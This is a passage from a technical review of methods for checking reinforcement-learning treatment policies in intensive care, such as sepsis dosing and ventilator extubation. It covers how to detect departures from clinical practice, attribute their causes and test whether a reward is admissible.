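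Festor and colleagues estimated a value of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. The first two figures come from different rewards, so the gap of 9.5 does not measure how much the safety penalties reduced performance. For example, if a policy makes one hazardous choice for every ten patients, adding a 30-point penalty lowers its value by 3 points, before discounting, with no change in its behaviour. A fair comparison would score both policies with the same reward.

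The values are also hard to interpret as survival rates. If survival still counted for +100 and death for −100, a value of 99.5 would mean about one death in 400 patients, ignoring discounting. Habli and colleagues put 90-day mortality among such patients at around 20 percent, which would give the doctors a value of about 60 rather than 0.

### Distance from a trusted policy

Counting hazards requires a list of them. Pan and colleagues tested whether a program could identify bad policies without such a list, by measuring how far each policy's actions were from those of a trusted policy. The trusted policy has to be acceptable but need not be the best possible. In a hospital, the doctors' behaviour policy could serve as the trusted policy.

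Their benchmark, Polynomaly, contains 74 policies from the traffic and COVID simulators, 38 of them problematic. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward and left out ambiguous cases, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Each detector runs the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compares the probabilities that the two policies assign to each action.

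One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance, which Pan and colleagues define as half the sum of (√p − √q)² over all actions, where p and q are the two policies' probabilities of each action. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies with no action in common. It is 0.68 between doctors who extubate 10 percent of the time and a policy that always extubates. The other measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares each policy with the average of the two.

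A detector then combines the distances into one score, using either their mean or their range. If a ventilator policy matches the doctors for 99 hours and differs by 0.68 in one other, the mean is only 0.007 but the range is 0.68. The range is better at detecting a brief departure, but it can miss a constant one, because a policy that differs by 0.68 at every step has a range of zero.

The table gives the probability, in percent, that a detector scores a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one. Guessing would give 50. The figures in brackets are F-1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies caught. A perfect detector would have an F-1 score of 1.

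| Task | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weight | 81.0 (0.82) | 81.0 (0.82) | 76.2 (0.82) |
| Merging traffic, speed monitored only near the merge | 74.6 (0.82) | 74.6 (0.82) | 57.1 (0.72) |
| Merging traffic, speed replaces commute time | 52.7 (0.58) | 55.4 (0.65) | 71.4 (0.84) |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weight | 88.9 (0.90) | 88.9 (0.90) | 74.1 (0.86) |
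| COVID, political cost ignored | 45.2 (0.71) | 59.5 (0.75) | 88.1 (0.92) |

No detector did well on every task. Both detectors based on the mean did about as well as guessing on the task that replaced commute time with average speed. The F-1 scores also overstate how well the detectors work, because Pan and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest score and many of the policies were problematic. In the first task, 7 of the 10 policies were problematic, so a detector that flagged every policy would score 2 × 0.7/(0.7 + 1) = 0.82, which is what all three detectors scored. Five of the 15 F-1 scores in the table are no higher than flagging every policy would give.

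A hospital can't run the unknown policy, so it can measure the policy's distance from recorded practice only in states that patients reached under doctors' care. The distance also doesn't distinguish improvements from mistakes, so a policy that corrects the doctors' habit of waiting too long to extubate could score as badly as one that extubates recklessly.

### Mortality and distance from the recommended dose

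Researchers have often tried to judge whether a policy's departure from recorded practice is good by plotting patients' mortality against the gap between the dose they received and the dose the policy recommended. If the plot is U-shaped, with mortality lowest at a gap of zero, the policy appears to recommend the best dose. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) took low mortality at a gap of zero as a sign that its policy was valid.

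The problem is that doctors give higher doses to sicker patients. Suppose there are three groups:

- mildly ill patients receive no vasopressor, and 10 percent die
- moderately ill patients receive a dose of 0.2, and 20 percent die
- severely ill patients receive a dose of 0.8, and 40 percent die

For a policy that never gives a vasopressor, the gaps are 0, 0.2 and 0.8, so mortality rises steadily with distance from the policy's recommendation. The plot shows only that sicker patients die more often, but it looks like evidence for withholding the drug from everyone.

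Gottesman and colleagues found this in real sepsis records. They plotted a learned policy beside one that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone, and all three produced U-shaped curves. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable, partly because typical doses in all but the top quartile were so small that recommending them looked much like recommending none.

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) repeated the warning, but researchers kept using the plots. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, presented one as evidence that their model was valid. Jia and colleagues obtained favourable plots for both their modified policy and the original, even though the original made the largest possible dose jump for 35 percent of patients. The plots could not reveal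 these jumps because they compare doses one step at a time.

*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) used a related measure, comparing two policies by how closely doctors' decisions had matched each one. Closer agreement with either policy was associated with less reported pain, but mortality up to 30 days after discharge was higher with closer agreement with policy A and lower with closer agreement with policy B. Comparing pain alone would have made policy A look good. But policy B tended to prescribe lower doses, and patients on lower doses may have been less ill to begin with, so severity of illness could explain the mortality result, as with the U-shaped plots.

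Xu and colleagues measured how closely policies agreed with doctors' treatment of patients who survived. A policy trained only on survival or death did worse on this measure than policies trained on other rewards. Survivors are a questionable standard because they tend to be less ill and need less treatment. A policy that treats everyone lightly could therefore match much of the care they received.

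Some differences between a learned policy and recorded practice are simple enough to compare with clinical guidelines. In the OVISS study, a learned rule for septic shock started the drug vasopressin earlier than in usual care, when norepinephrine doses were lower. According to CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, the odds of dying in hospital were 19 percent lower with earlier treatment. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care specialist, told the publication that the result supports existing guidelines on early vasopressin but does not show that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than doctors.

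### Reviewing individual patients

Clinicians can also read the charts of patients whom the policy would have treated differently. There are usually too many charts to read, and a chart doesn't show what would have happened under the policy. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, addressed both problems by generating a counterfactual trajectory for each patient, an estimate of how that patient's stay would have gone under the policy.

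The method starts with a model, learned from the records, of the probability p of each possible next state. It treats the next state as the one with the highest value of log p + g, where g is a random number drawn separately for each state from a Gumbel distribution. These random numbers stand for everything about the patient that the model leaves out. The method infers which values of g could have produced the recorded outcome, keeps them fixed, and replaces the probabilities for the recorded action with those for the policy's action.

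In the ventilator example, suppose doctors extubate 100 borderline patients today and 30 extubations fail, whereas only 10 would fail tomorrow. Under the Gumbel model, the 70 extubations that succeeded would also have succeeded tomorrow, because waiting only improves the odds. Of the 30 that failed, 20 would have succeeded after a day's wait and 10 would still have failed. A clinician could then read the charts of the 30 patients to judge whether waiting would plausibly have helped.

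The records can't confirm this account. Suppose instead that each patient's result tomorrow is unrelated to the result today. Then 27 of the 30 failures would have succeeded, and 7 of the 70 successes would have failed. The total is again 10 failures, so both accounts fit the data, but they differ on what would have happened to individual patients. Oberst and Sontag prove that their model rules out some unintuitive results, such as a success turning into a failure here, but they acknowledge that no data can test the assumption behind it.

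One experiment used a simple sepsis simulator with four vital signs. The simulated doctors knew all four and whether the patient had diabetes, and they nearly always chose the best treatment. The policy was learned from 1,000 of their trajectories with blood glucose and diabetes status hidden. Weighted importance sampling and simulations from the learned model both gave the policy a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment, but it actually performed much worse.

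Oberst and Sontag then generated five counterfactual trajectories for each patient. In about 10 percent of the cases, the patient had died but the model predicted discharge under the policy. One such patient's chart showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, because the three vital signs available to it were normal. A reviewer with the full chart could notice this fault even though the model had no information about glucose.

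Ji and colleagues used a simpler version on their rebuilt AI Clinician. They simulated new trajectories from the learned model, without trying to hold each patient's luck fixed, and picked cases in which the policy was unusually aggressive or the predicted outcome unusually good. One patient was recovering well from heart surgery. Doctors most often gave patients in a similar state 30 mL of fluid and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor, which would probably have raised her risk of fluid in the lungs. Another patient had died of lung disease and advanced lung cancer, yet all five simulations predicted that he would survive with changes to his fluids and vasopressors.

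Several of the first patient's simulations ended with her leaving intensive care while still on a vasopressor, whereas doctors normally wean patients off the drug and monitor them first. Ji and colleagues had not set out to count such cases, but they then checked all the trajectories that ended in discharge and survival. The patient was still on a vasopressor at the end of 4.9 percent of those in the training records and 52.8 percent of those in the simulations of the policy.

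## Deciding what caused a departure

A reviewer who finds a departure needs to know its cause before changing the reward. Suppose a ventilator policy recommends extubating a group of patients a day earlier than their doctors did. The reward may lack something that made the doctors wait, or the doctors may have been too cautious. They may also have noticed a weak cough that nobody entered in the chart. There may be too few similar patients who came off the ventilator early to estimate the result, or another training run might have produced a different policy.

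| Cause | What it predicts | Most useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted constraint | A modest, clinically sensible change to the reward removes the departure | Change the reward weights or add the suspected term |
| Real improvement | The departure persists under every reward that experts find reasonable | Change the reward weights, then ask experts to review cases |
| Information missing from the records | The estimated benefit disappears once the analysis allows for a plausible hidden factor | Bound the effect of unrecorded variables |
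| Too little data | Doctors rarely took the action in those states | Check support |
| Unstable training | The departure comes and goes while the reward stays the same | Change only the random seed or the state description |

Several causes can operate at once. It makes sense to test for instability and thin data first, because those tests need only computer time and a departure that fails them isn't worth a clinician's time.

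### Changing the seed or the state description

Training a neural network starts from random numbers, which a setting called the seed determines. If a new seed changes the policy while everything else stays the same, the reward can't have caused the change.

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) ran this test and several related ones on data from 7,956 sepsis patients. They trained a deep Q-network, a neural-network relative of fitted Q-iteration. Their baseline used one-hour steps, included past doses in the state, and rewarded each fall in a patient's predicted risk of dying within 30 days. They then varied these choices and compared how often the resulting policies recommended each of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

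| Change from the baseline | Effect on the recommendations |
|---|---|
| Past doses left out of the state | 1.6 to 1.8 times as much vasopressor and 1.7 to 3.1 times as much fluid |
| Four-hour steps | Vasopressors 40% more often, fluid alone 34% less often |
| Reward for long-term survival and condition at the end of the stay | High fluid doses more often, with the maximum dose 40% of the time in one version |
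| Another standard network for summarising the patient's history | Fluid more often |
| New seed | Large changes in vasopressor doses, small changes in fluid |

The policies from different seeds had similar estimated values, so the estimates gave no reason to prefer one over another. But in the baseline version, every seed produced a policy that differed substantially from the doctors' practice. Instability across seeds could therefore explain the particular doses each policy chose, but not why all the policies departed from that practice.

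The other rows are harder to interpret. For each setting, Lu and colleagues trained five networks and kept the one with the highest estimated value, so part of the difference between two settings may come from the seeds. This matters most for the long-term rewards, where results varied more between seeds. The effect of the time step also depended on the type of network. Longer steps led to more high vasopressor doses with one type and more high fluid doses with the other, and there is no medical reason to prefer either.

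The effect of leaving out past doses has a medical explanation. Too much fluid can flood the lungs, so doctors give less to patients who have already had a lot, and those patients also tend to do worse. A learner that can't distinguish them from other patients associates light treatment with poor outcomes and so favors more treatment. Without past doses, the baseline network recommended some vasopressor at every time point. Three earlier sepsis systems also left past doses out of the state. A designer who saw only the resulting policy might add a penalty for heavy dosing, but the remedy was to add past doses, which were already in the records, to the state.

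To check an individual departure, a reviewer can train 20 policies that differ only in seed and count how many make the same departure. One that appears in 19 of the 20 runs deserves an explanation, while one that appears in nine may not. Lu and colleagues suggest looking for recommendations that policies from many settings share, then having experts assess only those.

### Checking support

A departure that appears with every random seed can still depend on a handful of patients, because every seed learns from the same records. In the states where Ji and colleagues found that the rebuilt AI Clinician differed most from doctors' practice, doctors had taken the recommended action about six times per state.

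Results from only six patients can easily be misleading. If 80 percent of patients survive whatever the treatment, there is a 26 percent chance that all six who received a particular treatment survived. If ten treatments are each given to six patients, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is 95 percent. An algorithm that picks the highest value will usually pick a treatment with a perfect record. A minimum count helps only if it is high enough. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) also rebuilt the AI Clinician and estimated values for any action that doctors had taken more than five times in a state.

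The reviewer can raise the minimum to 50 patients, retrain, and see whether the departure remains. The minimum should count patients rather than decisions because one long stay can supply many similar decisions. If the departure disappears, the records contain too few cases to show whether the action is good, but the reward may still be wrong. Extubation at night, for example, would fail the support test even though the reward wrongly favours it.

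### Changing the reward weights

If there is enough data on a departure, the reviewer can calculate how large a missing penalty would have to be to justify what the doctors did. In the borderline ventilator example, waiting a day was the better choice when d(4 + p) > 1, where d is the reduction in the chance of reintubation and p is the missing penalty for each reintubation. The missing penalty must therefore exceed 1/d − 4.

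When waiting lowers the chance of reintubation from 30 to 10 percent, the required penalty is only 1, so a reward without the penalty is probably missing something. If waiting lowers the chance only from 5 to 4 percent, the required penalty is 1/0.01 − 4 = 96. Few doctors would keep patients on ventilators for 96 extra days in total to prevent one reintubation. For these patients, the policy is probably right to extubate earlier, unless waiting served some other purpose or the estimate of d is wrong.

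When nobody knows the right weights, the reviewer can try a range. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) did this in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* for two ventilator settings in COVID-19 patients, the oxygen concentration and the pressure the ventilator keeps in the lungs at the end of each breath. Their reward combined short-term changes in gas exchange with a final component for survival, length of stay and where the patient went afterwards. They trained 69,120 models on records from Dutch intensive care units, using six relative weights from 0.25 to 8, and derived two policies from each model. One always took the action with the highest value, and the other could move each setting by only one step at a time.

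Of these 138,240 policies, 17,182 scored well in an off-policy evaluation. Roggeveen and colleagues then scored those policies under the five weightings not used to train them, and only 9,635 (56 percent) still scored well. The other 44 percent had scored well at least partly because of one choice of weights. Chance probably contributed too, since the study had only 1,118 admissions and set aside 30 percent of them for testing.

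One model in the top tenth passed both rounds but gave unusually low values to one combination, a pressure of 10 to 14 centimetres of water with 80 to 100 percent oxygen. A policy based on this model would rarely recommend that combination. Its other recommendations looked reasonable, but Roggeveen and colleagues thought the bias might rule it out for clinical use. They found the bias by plotting the model's values for each action, since it had not shown up in the scores.

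More generally, the scores can fail to reveal that a component is missing from the reward. All six rewards contained the same components, so a policy could exploit the lack of a penalty for extubating at night, for example, and still score well under every weighting.

To test for a missing feature, the reviewer has to add the suspected term to the reward and retrain the policy. A large enough penalty will remove any departure, including a useful one, so clinicians should set its size before anyone sees its effect. If that penalty removes the night-time extubations and leaves daytime decisions unchanged, the missing rule is a convincing explanation.

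As with the retrained AI Clinician, the policies' estimated values before and after such a change aren't comparable. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) calls direct comparisons of this kind "ill-posed". The reviewer can compare the policies' actions instead, or score every policy on every reward as Roggeveen and colleagues did.

### Information that doctors had and the records lack

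The remaining tests assume that the records show what an action does, but they may not. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a doctor who bases treatment decisions partly on the chart and partly on private information or intuition. If that private information also affects the outcome, it is an unobserved confounder. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that this misleads a learner because selecting the records in which people took an action also changes the distribution of the hidden factor.

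Imagine 100 patients with identical charts, half of whom have a strong cough and half a weak one. Extubation succeeds for 90 percent of those with a strong cough and 50 percent of those with a weak one. The doctors hear the cough but don't record it, and they extubate 45 of the strong group and 5 of the weak. On average, 43 of these 50 extubations succeed, or 86 percent. A policy that sees only the chart can't separate the groups, so it must treat all 100 patients the same way. If it extubates them, 70 percent of the extubations succeed. Someone relying on the records would expect 14 failures per 100 patients, but the policy would cause 30.

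This departure looks exactly like an improvement. Plenty of data supports it, it appears with every seed, and it may persist under any reasonable change to the reward. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help, because such records generally don't determine the value of a policy, whatever the sample size (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025, *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*).

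Their example is a robot that must choose between big and small steps, where the right size depends on a disturbance missing from the data. At the start of the walk, the true value of being stable is 5.5 points and the true value of being unstable is 5. A standard method gives 10 for both when applied to the records of a skilled demonstrator, who responds to the disturbance. When applied to the records of an incompetent demonstrator, it gives −42 for being stable and −23 for being unstable. A learner would conclude that balance is useless from the skilled demonstrator's records and that it is harmful from the incompetent demonstrator's.

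### Bounding a hidden variable's effect

The records give only a range for the true value. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim calculate an upper limit by using the recorded results for cases where the demonstrator took the action and assuming the best possible result for the rest. For the ventilator patients, that gives 0.5 × 86 + 0.5 × 100 = 93 percent success. Assuming the worst possible result for the rest gives a lower limit of 43 percent. The true figure is 70 percent, but the range also includes figures that would make the policy excellent or terrible.

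Sensitivity analysis narrows the range by assuming a limit on how much the hidden variable could have influenced the doctors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes this limit as a number Γ, at least 1, that caps the variable's effect on the odds of an action. In one version, Γ limits how far the odds given the hidden variable can be from the odds estimated from the chart.

The doctors extubated half of the patients, so the estimated odds of extubation are 1. If Γ is 2, each patient's true odds were between 1/2 and 2, so the chance of extubation was between one-third and two-thirds. Each extubated patient therefore counts as between 1.5 and 3 of the original 100. The 7 recorded failures count as at most 21, so extubating everyone would succeed at least 79 percent of the time. For this lower bound to fall to the true rate of 70 percent, each failure must count as 30/7,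 or about 4.3, patients, which requires a Γ of about 3.3.

A clinician can judge that figure by asking whether something at the bedside could have more than tripled the odds that a doctor would extubate, or cut them by more than two-thirds. A weak cough clearly could, since in the example it changes the odds from 1 to 1/9. If erasing a policy's advantage took a Γ of 50, a hidden variable would be a poor explanation for the departure.

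The method works less well for a long series of decisions. If a hidden variable can double the odds at each of 20 hourly decisions, the effects can compound to a factor of about a million. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that bounds of this kind become uninformative after more than a handful of steps. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) gets tighter bounds by assuming that the hidden variable affects only one decision. In a sepsis simulation that compared treatment with and without antibiotics, its method worked for Γ up to 5.6, compared with 1.75 for a simpler bound. The one-decision assumption might fit the removal of a breathing tube, but it would not fit hourly adjustment of sedation.

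### Looking for signs of hidden information

Some 2025 and 2026 studies look for more direct evidence. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) uses a check from medical statistics. The check reweights patients by the estimated probability of the treatment they received, then tests whether groups that received different treatments have similar measurements. If they don't, the model of the doctors' decisions is wrong or incomplete. On the standard sepsis records, the paper concludes that either existing studies are at high risk of bias or the check is inadequate, or both. These two explanations were hard to tell apart because the weights became so variable within about four time steps.

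Spear and colleagues present the check as a test for hidden confounding, but stress that passing it isn't enough. In the ventilator example, all 100 patients have identical charts, so the extubated and ventilated groups match on everything recorded, yet the estimated success rate is 16 points too high.

A recorded stand-in for the hidden variable is more useful. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a simulated dosing problem in which the best dose depends on a patient's unrecorded sensitivity to the drug. A learner that used a noisy measurement related to sensitivity outperformed a standard one, and its advantage grew as the doctors' decisions depended more on sensitivity. For a weak cough, the stand-in might be a nurse's note or how often staff suctioned the patient's airway. If the policy stops extubating patients with weak coughs once the state includes the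 stand-in, missing information was the likely cause.

A hidden decision can also distort imitation. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) were concerned about patients who move to comfort care. Doctors reduce these patients' vasopressors because the goal has changed, but the study's records don't label the change. Ren and Liao trained one model to copy doctors' doses, then raised only the lactate values in patients' charts. High lactate is a sign of shock, and guidelines call for more treatment, but at moderate to high levels the model recommended about 15 percent less treatment than at the lowest level.

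A second model, which used conservative Q-learning and was not given past doses, recommended steadily more, up to about 10 percent. Yet the copying model had done better on standard measures, predicting doctors' doses more accurately and having a slightly higher estimated value (65.3 compared with 63.4). Comfort care is a plausible explanation for the copying model's behaviour, but Ren and Liao could not confirm it without labels. The second model may also have overestimated the benefit of treatment, since Lu and colleagues found that leaving out past doses can have this effect.

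### Expert case review

Experts can consider possibilities that nobody has turned into a variable. Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from old records. For three of the patients, the clinicians also saw advice from the team's rebuilt version of the AI Clinician. The team chose moments when the system's recommendation differed from what doctors usually did for patients in that state.

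The clinicians' objections pointed to different causes:

- Eleven wanted a bedside assessment, such as raising the patient's legs to see whether blood pressure responds to fluid. The system had no such information.
- Eight expected the system to follow guidelines, which call for fluids before vasopressors. A reward based only on survival contains no such rule.
- Some found the doses absurd. The middle of the five fluid levels was 75 millilitres over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". This came from the way the designers had divided doses into levels, and changing the reward would not fix it.

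However, an objection only suggests a possible cause. The clinicians who cited guidelines may have been rejecting good advice, since some evidence favours earlier vasopressors. Reviewers of old charts also lack the bedside information, so they can name the examination they would have wanted but can't supply its result.

The case of one patient in the study, a 63-year-old woman with low blood pressure, illustrates the risk of treating the recorded decision as the standard. Her doctor increased the vasopressor and left fluids unchanged, while the system recommended more fluid and no change in vasopressor. A few senior doctors considered her case without seeing the system's advice, and most of them made the same recommendation as the system.

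Reviewers should make their own decision before they see the policy's. Participants' choices fully matched those of the senior majority 63 percent of the time without the system's advice and 50 percent of the time with it, although most of the decisions that differed from the majority didn't fully match the system either.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician's developers and critics gave different explanations for the same departures. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noted an odd result in the original paper, where a policy that never gave fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors in most of 500 versions of the model. They attributed this to importance weighting. The doctors' score includes very sick patients who die despite good care, but those patients can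 drop out of a policy's score when it recommends a different treatment from the one they received.

In their published reply, Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the score for the no-treatment policy came only from the healthiest patients. They denied that the same bias explained the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. That is a good answer to the charge that the system had learned not to treat patients, but it doesn't show that the patients whose treatment matched the recommendations were typical. The developers had also used the same kind of estimate to choose the best of the 500 versions.

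Jeter and colleagues also built their own version, using one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during much of a 15-hour period in which blood pressure was below the recommended minimum. They attributed this partly to an omitted constraint, since the reward had no blood-pressure term. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that a single case proves little. They noted that the patient's own doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, and thought this was probably due to external factors missing from the records. Clinical notes might have settled the disagreement, but neither paper reports any.

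The two groups disagreed in a similar way about giving vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. The critics considered this plainly harmful and suggested that four-hour steps could cause it. If a patient's pressure fell, a doctor gave a vasopressor, and the pressure recovered, all within one step, the summary would show a vasopressor and a normal pressure. The developers replied that earlier, low-dose treatment might be an improvement, and cited a randomised trial in which early vasopressors controlled shock more often. That trial treated patients already in septic shock, so it provides little evidence about those with normal pressure.

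Lu and colleagues' results, from a different algorithm, partly support the critics. Their policies recommended vasopressors 40 percent more often with four-hour steps than with one-hour steps. But even the one-hour policies recommended vasopressors much more often than doctors did, so step length is at most part of the explanation.

As evidence for their model, Komorowski and colleagues reported that it predicted 22.47 percent mortality under the doctors' treatment, close to the actual 22.5 percent. This comparison tests the model on treatments that doctors commonly gave, but it can't validate predictions for the disputed treatments, which they rarely gave. The reply accepts that the system may have learned some wrong decisions and needs testing on new patients before any clinical use.

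### Against presuming that the designer erred

Prasad and colleagues thought that when a policy departs from practice, an omitted constraint is the more likely explanation. The dispute over sepsis shows why that presumption is weak. The critics argued that the two-thirds of patients who never received a vasopressor did not need the system. Komorowski and colleagues answered that this argument treats human doctors as the gold standard. Their original paper had started from evidence that current use of fluids and vasopressors is "suboptimal" and probably harms some patients. A later paper by some of the critics, Jeter, Lehman and colleagues' *Learning to Treat Hypotensive Episodes in Sepsis Patients*, describes the best treatment as controversial and says it varies from one clinician to another.

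If recorded practice is poor, changing the reward until the policy agrees with it defeats the purpose of training a policy. For the ventilator patients whose risk of reintubation falls only from 5 to 4 percent, waiting a day adds one ventilator-day and, with a penalty of 10, avoids an expected loss of 0.14. A designer who wrongly assumes that the doctors had a good reason to wait therefore gives up 0.86 points for every such patient.

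Records also mix good and bad decisions. In *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) simulated type 2 diabetes care by clinicians of varying ability. A policy trained on all their decisions equally did worse than the clinicians. A policy that gave more weight to the better clinicians' decisions outperformed both by 15 percentage points on the paper's measure of diabetes control. The patients were synthetic, and the researchers work for a company that is developing this approach. A real hospital would also have to identify its better clinicians, which is difficult when some treat sicker patients.

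There is still good reason for caution, because wrongly rejecting an improvement leaves patients with the care they already receive, while wrongly accepting a harmful departure exposes them to a new risk. This is a reason to withhold the recommendation until the cause is clear, but it is not evidence that the reward is wrong. A designer who adds a penalty just to restore agreement with the doctors may write their habit of waiting too long into the reward as though it were a safety rule.

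## Testing whether a reward is admissible

A designer who can't explain every departure can restrict the reward instead. In 2020, Prasad and colleagues defined a reward as admissible if its optimal policy scores close to past practice and the records contain enough evidence to estimate that score with confidence. If the designer's weights fail this test, the next step is to search for the nearest weights that pass.

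### Rewards consistent with expert behaviour

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, supplied the starting point. They assumed that an expert's policy is nearly optimal under the true reward, even though nobody knows the true weights. That rules out any weights under which the expert does much worse than the best possible policy. The remaining weights w satisfy

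w·μ_E ≥ w·μ − ε for every achievable μ

where μ_E holds the expert's feature expectations and ε is the largest shortfall allowed. Each policy gives one inequality, which keeps all the weights on one side of a flat boundary (a half-space). The consistent rewards lie where all the half-spaces overlap. Any such overlap is convex, so the average of two consistent rewards is also consistent.

There are too many policies to check one by one, but checking the best one is enough, so a program trains the optimal policy for w. If the expert scores at most ε below that policy, it also scores at most ε below every other policy. If not, the optimal policy's inequality gives a boundary with w on one side and every consistent reward on the other. Computer scientists call a procedure that returns such a boundary a separation oracle.

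Huang and colleagues looked for the policy with the best worst-case score across all consistent rewards, rather than picking one reward from the set. In their example, an expert takes a route that earns 100 points under one reward and 70 under another, while a second route earns 90 under both. With ε = 25, both rewards are consistent, because the expert's route is never more than 20 points below the better route. The method chooses the second route because its worst-case score is 90, compared with 70 for the expert's.

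In the test, the expert's grid had four types of terrain, and the agent's much larger grid had a fifth. Since the expert had never encountered the fifth type, the demonstrations put no limit on how bad it might be, and in 100 runs the worst-case policy avoided it completely. This protects against an omitted constraint, but only if the reward has a feature for the unfamiliar thing. The policy would also have avoided the fifth type even if that terrain had been harmless.

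### Staying close to past performance

Prasad and colleagues wanted a reward close to the designer's own, with past practice as a guardrail. They replaced the difference in scores with a ratio, because estimated values can vary greatly in size, and they allowed the ratio to deviate in both directions:

1/Δc ≤ w·μ_b / w·μ ≤ Δc

Here μ_b is the average of the doctors' feature totals in the records, μ is the corresponding average for the policy trained on w, and Δc is a tolerance of at least 1. The ventilator study used Δc = 1.8, so past practice had to score between 56 and 180 percent of the policy's value. Prasad and colleagues recommend a larger tolerance when the recorded decisions are badly biased.

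If training finds the true optimum, the upper limit is redundant, though Prasad and colleagues do not mention this. An optimal policy scores at least as well as the doctors under the reward it optimises, so the ratio can't exceed 1. That leaves only the lower limit, which requires past practice to earn at least 1/Δc of the best possible score. Huang and colleagues had already suggested this requirement as a variant of their own definition, with 1 − ε in place of 1/Δc. With an exact solver, the two-sided rule therefore assumes that the doctors were nearly optimal, although Prasad and colleagues present it as a way to avoid that assumption.

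In practice the ratio can exceed 1, because fitted Q-iteration may produce a poor policy or importance weighting may underestimate a good one. A reward that fails at the upper limit therefore indicates a problem with training or estimation, which the designer should fix before changing any weights.

### Having enough evidence

For the other condition, the program estimates the policy's value from each logged trajectory, using the version of importance weighting that leaves out ratios for later steps. The mean of these estimates is the policy's estimated value. The empirical Bernstein inequality then gives a lower limit, V_lb, which the true value exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ. With N trajectories whose estimates have a standard deviation of s, the limit is

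V_lb = mean − s√(2 ln(2/δ)/N) − 7b ln(2/δ)/(3(N − 1))

where b is the largest value possible. Suppose there are 1,000 trajectories with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, b is 20, and δ is 0.05. The lower limit is 10 − 0.43 − 0.17 = 9.40, or 94 percent of the estimate.

A reward is evaluable if the lower limit is at least a fraction 1 − Δe of the estimate. In the ventilator study Δe was 0.4, which requires 60 percent. To express the condition in terms of the weights, Prasad and colleagues bound each feature separately and collect the results in a vector μ_lb. It contains a feature's lower limit if the weight is positive and its upper limit if the weight is negative. The condition becomes

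w·μ_lb ≥ (1 − Δe) w·μ

The paper treats the sum of the separate limits as equal to the limit on the total, but the limit on the total is usually lower. If two independent features have standard deviations of 3 and 4 and each has a weight of 0.5, their weighted sum has a standard deviation of 2.5, while bounding them separately gives 3.5. The error is on the safe side because it makes the test stricter.

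Dropping the last term of the inequality is riskier. Prasad and colleagues leave it out because, they say, the threshold Δe absorbs it, and they define b as the highest value a policy can achieve. But b has to be at least as large as the largest weighted estimate that a single trajectory could produce. If doctors chose each of 20 recorded actions with probability 0.8 and the new policy always chooses them, the importance weight is about 87. If b grew by the same factor, the last term in the example would rise from 0.17 to about 15, more than the whole estimated value. Without the term, the lower limit is a reasonable measure of how much the estimates vary, but the stated probability no longer applies.

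### Accepting or rejecting a reward

The full test takes the proposed weights w and proceeds as follows:

1. Train a policy on w and estimate μ and μ_lb from the records.
2. Reject w if the policy scores too far above past practice, meaning w·μ > Δc w·μ_b.
3. Reject w if the policy scores too far below it, meaning w·μ_b > Δc w·μ.
4. Reject w if the evidence is too thin, meaning w·μ_lb < (1 − Δe) w·μ.
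5. Otherwise, accept w.

Each rejection also returns a half-space, which the search uses to change the weights. Suppose a reward has two features, and the doctors' feature expectations are (4, 6). The designer puts all the weight on the first feature, and the resulting policy has feature expectations of (10, 2). The policy scores 10, which is more than Δc = 2 times the doctors' score of 4, so the test rejects the reward. The half-space is w·(μ − 2μ_b) ≤ 0, or 2w₁ − 10w₂ ≤ 0, so the second feature, to which the designer gave no weight, needs at least a fifth of the first feature's weight. A different policy may be optimal under the new weights, so the program has to train and test again.

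### Searching for the nearest admissible reward

The search adapts "follow the perturbed leader", an algorithm that Huang and colleagues used to find their worst-case policy. In each round, the program does three things:

1. It adds up the weights from earlier rounds, adds random noise, and trains a policy on the result.
2. It estimates that policy's feature expectations, adds noise to them as well, and works out the half-spaces.
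3. It finds the weights within those half-spaces that are closest to the designer's.

At the end, it averages the weights from all the rounds. It also returns a mixed policy, which picks one of the trained policies at random.

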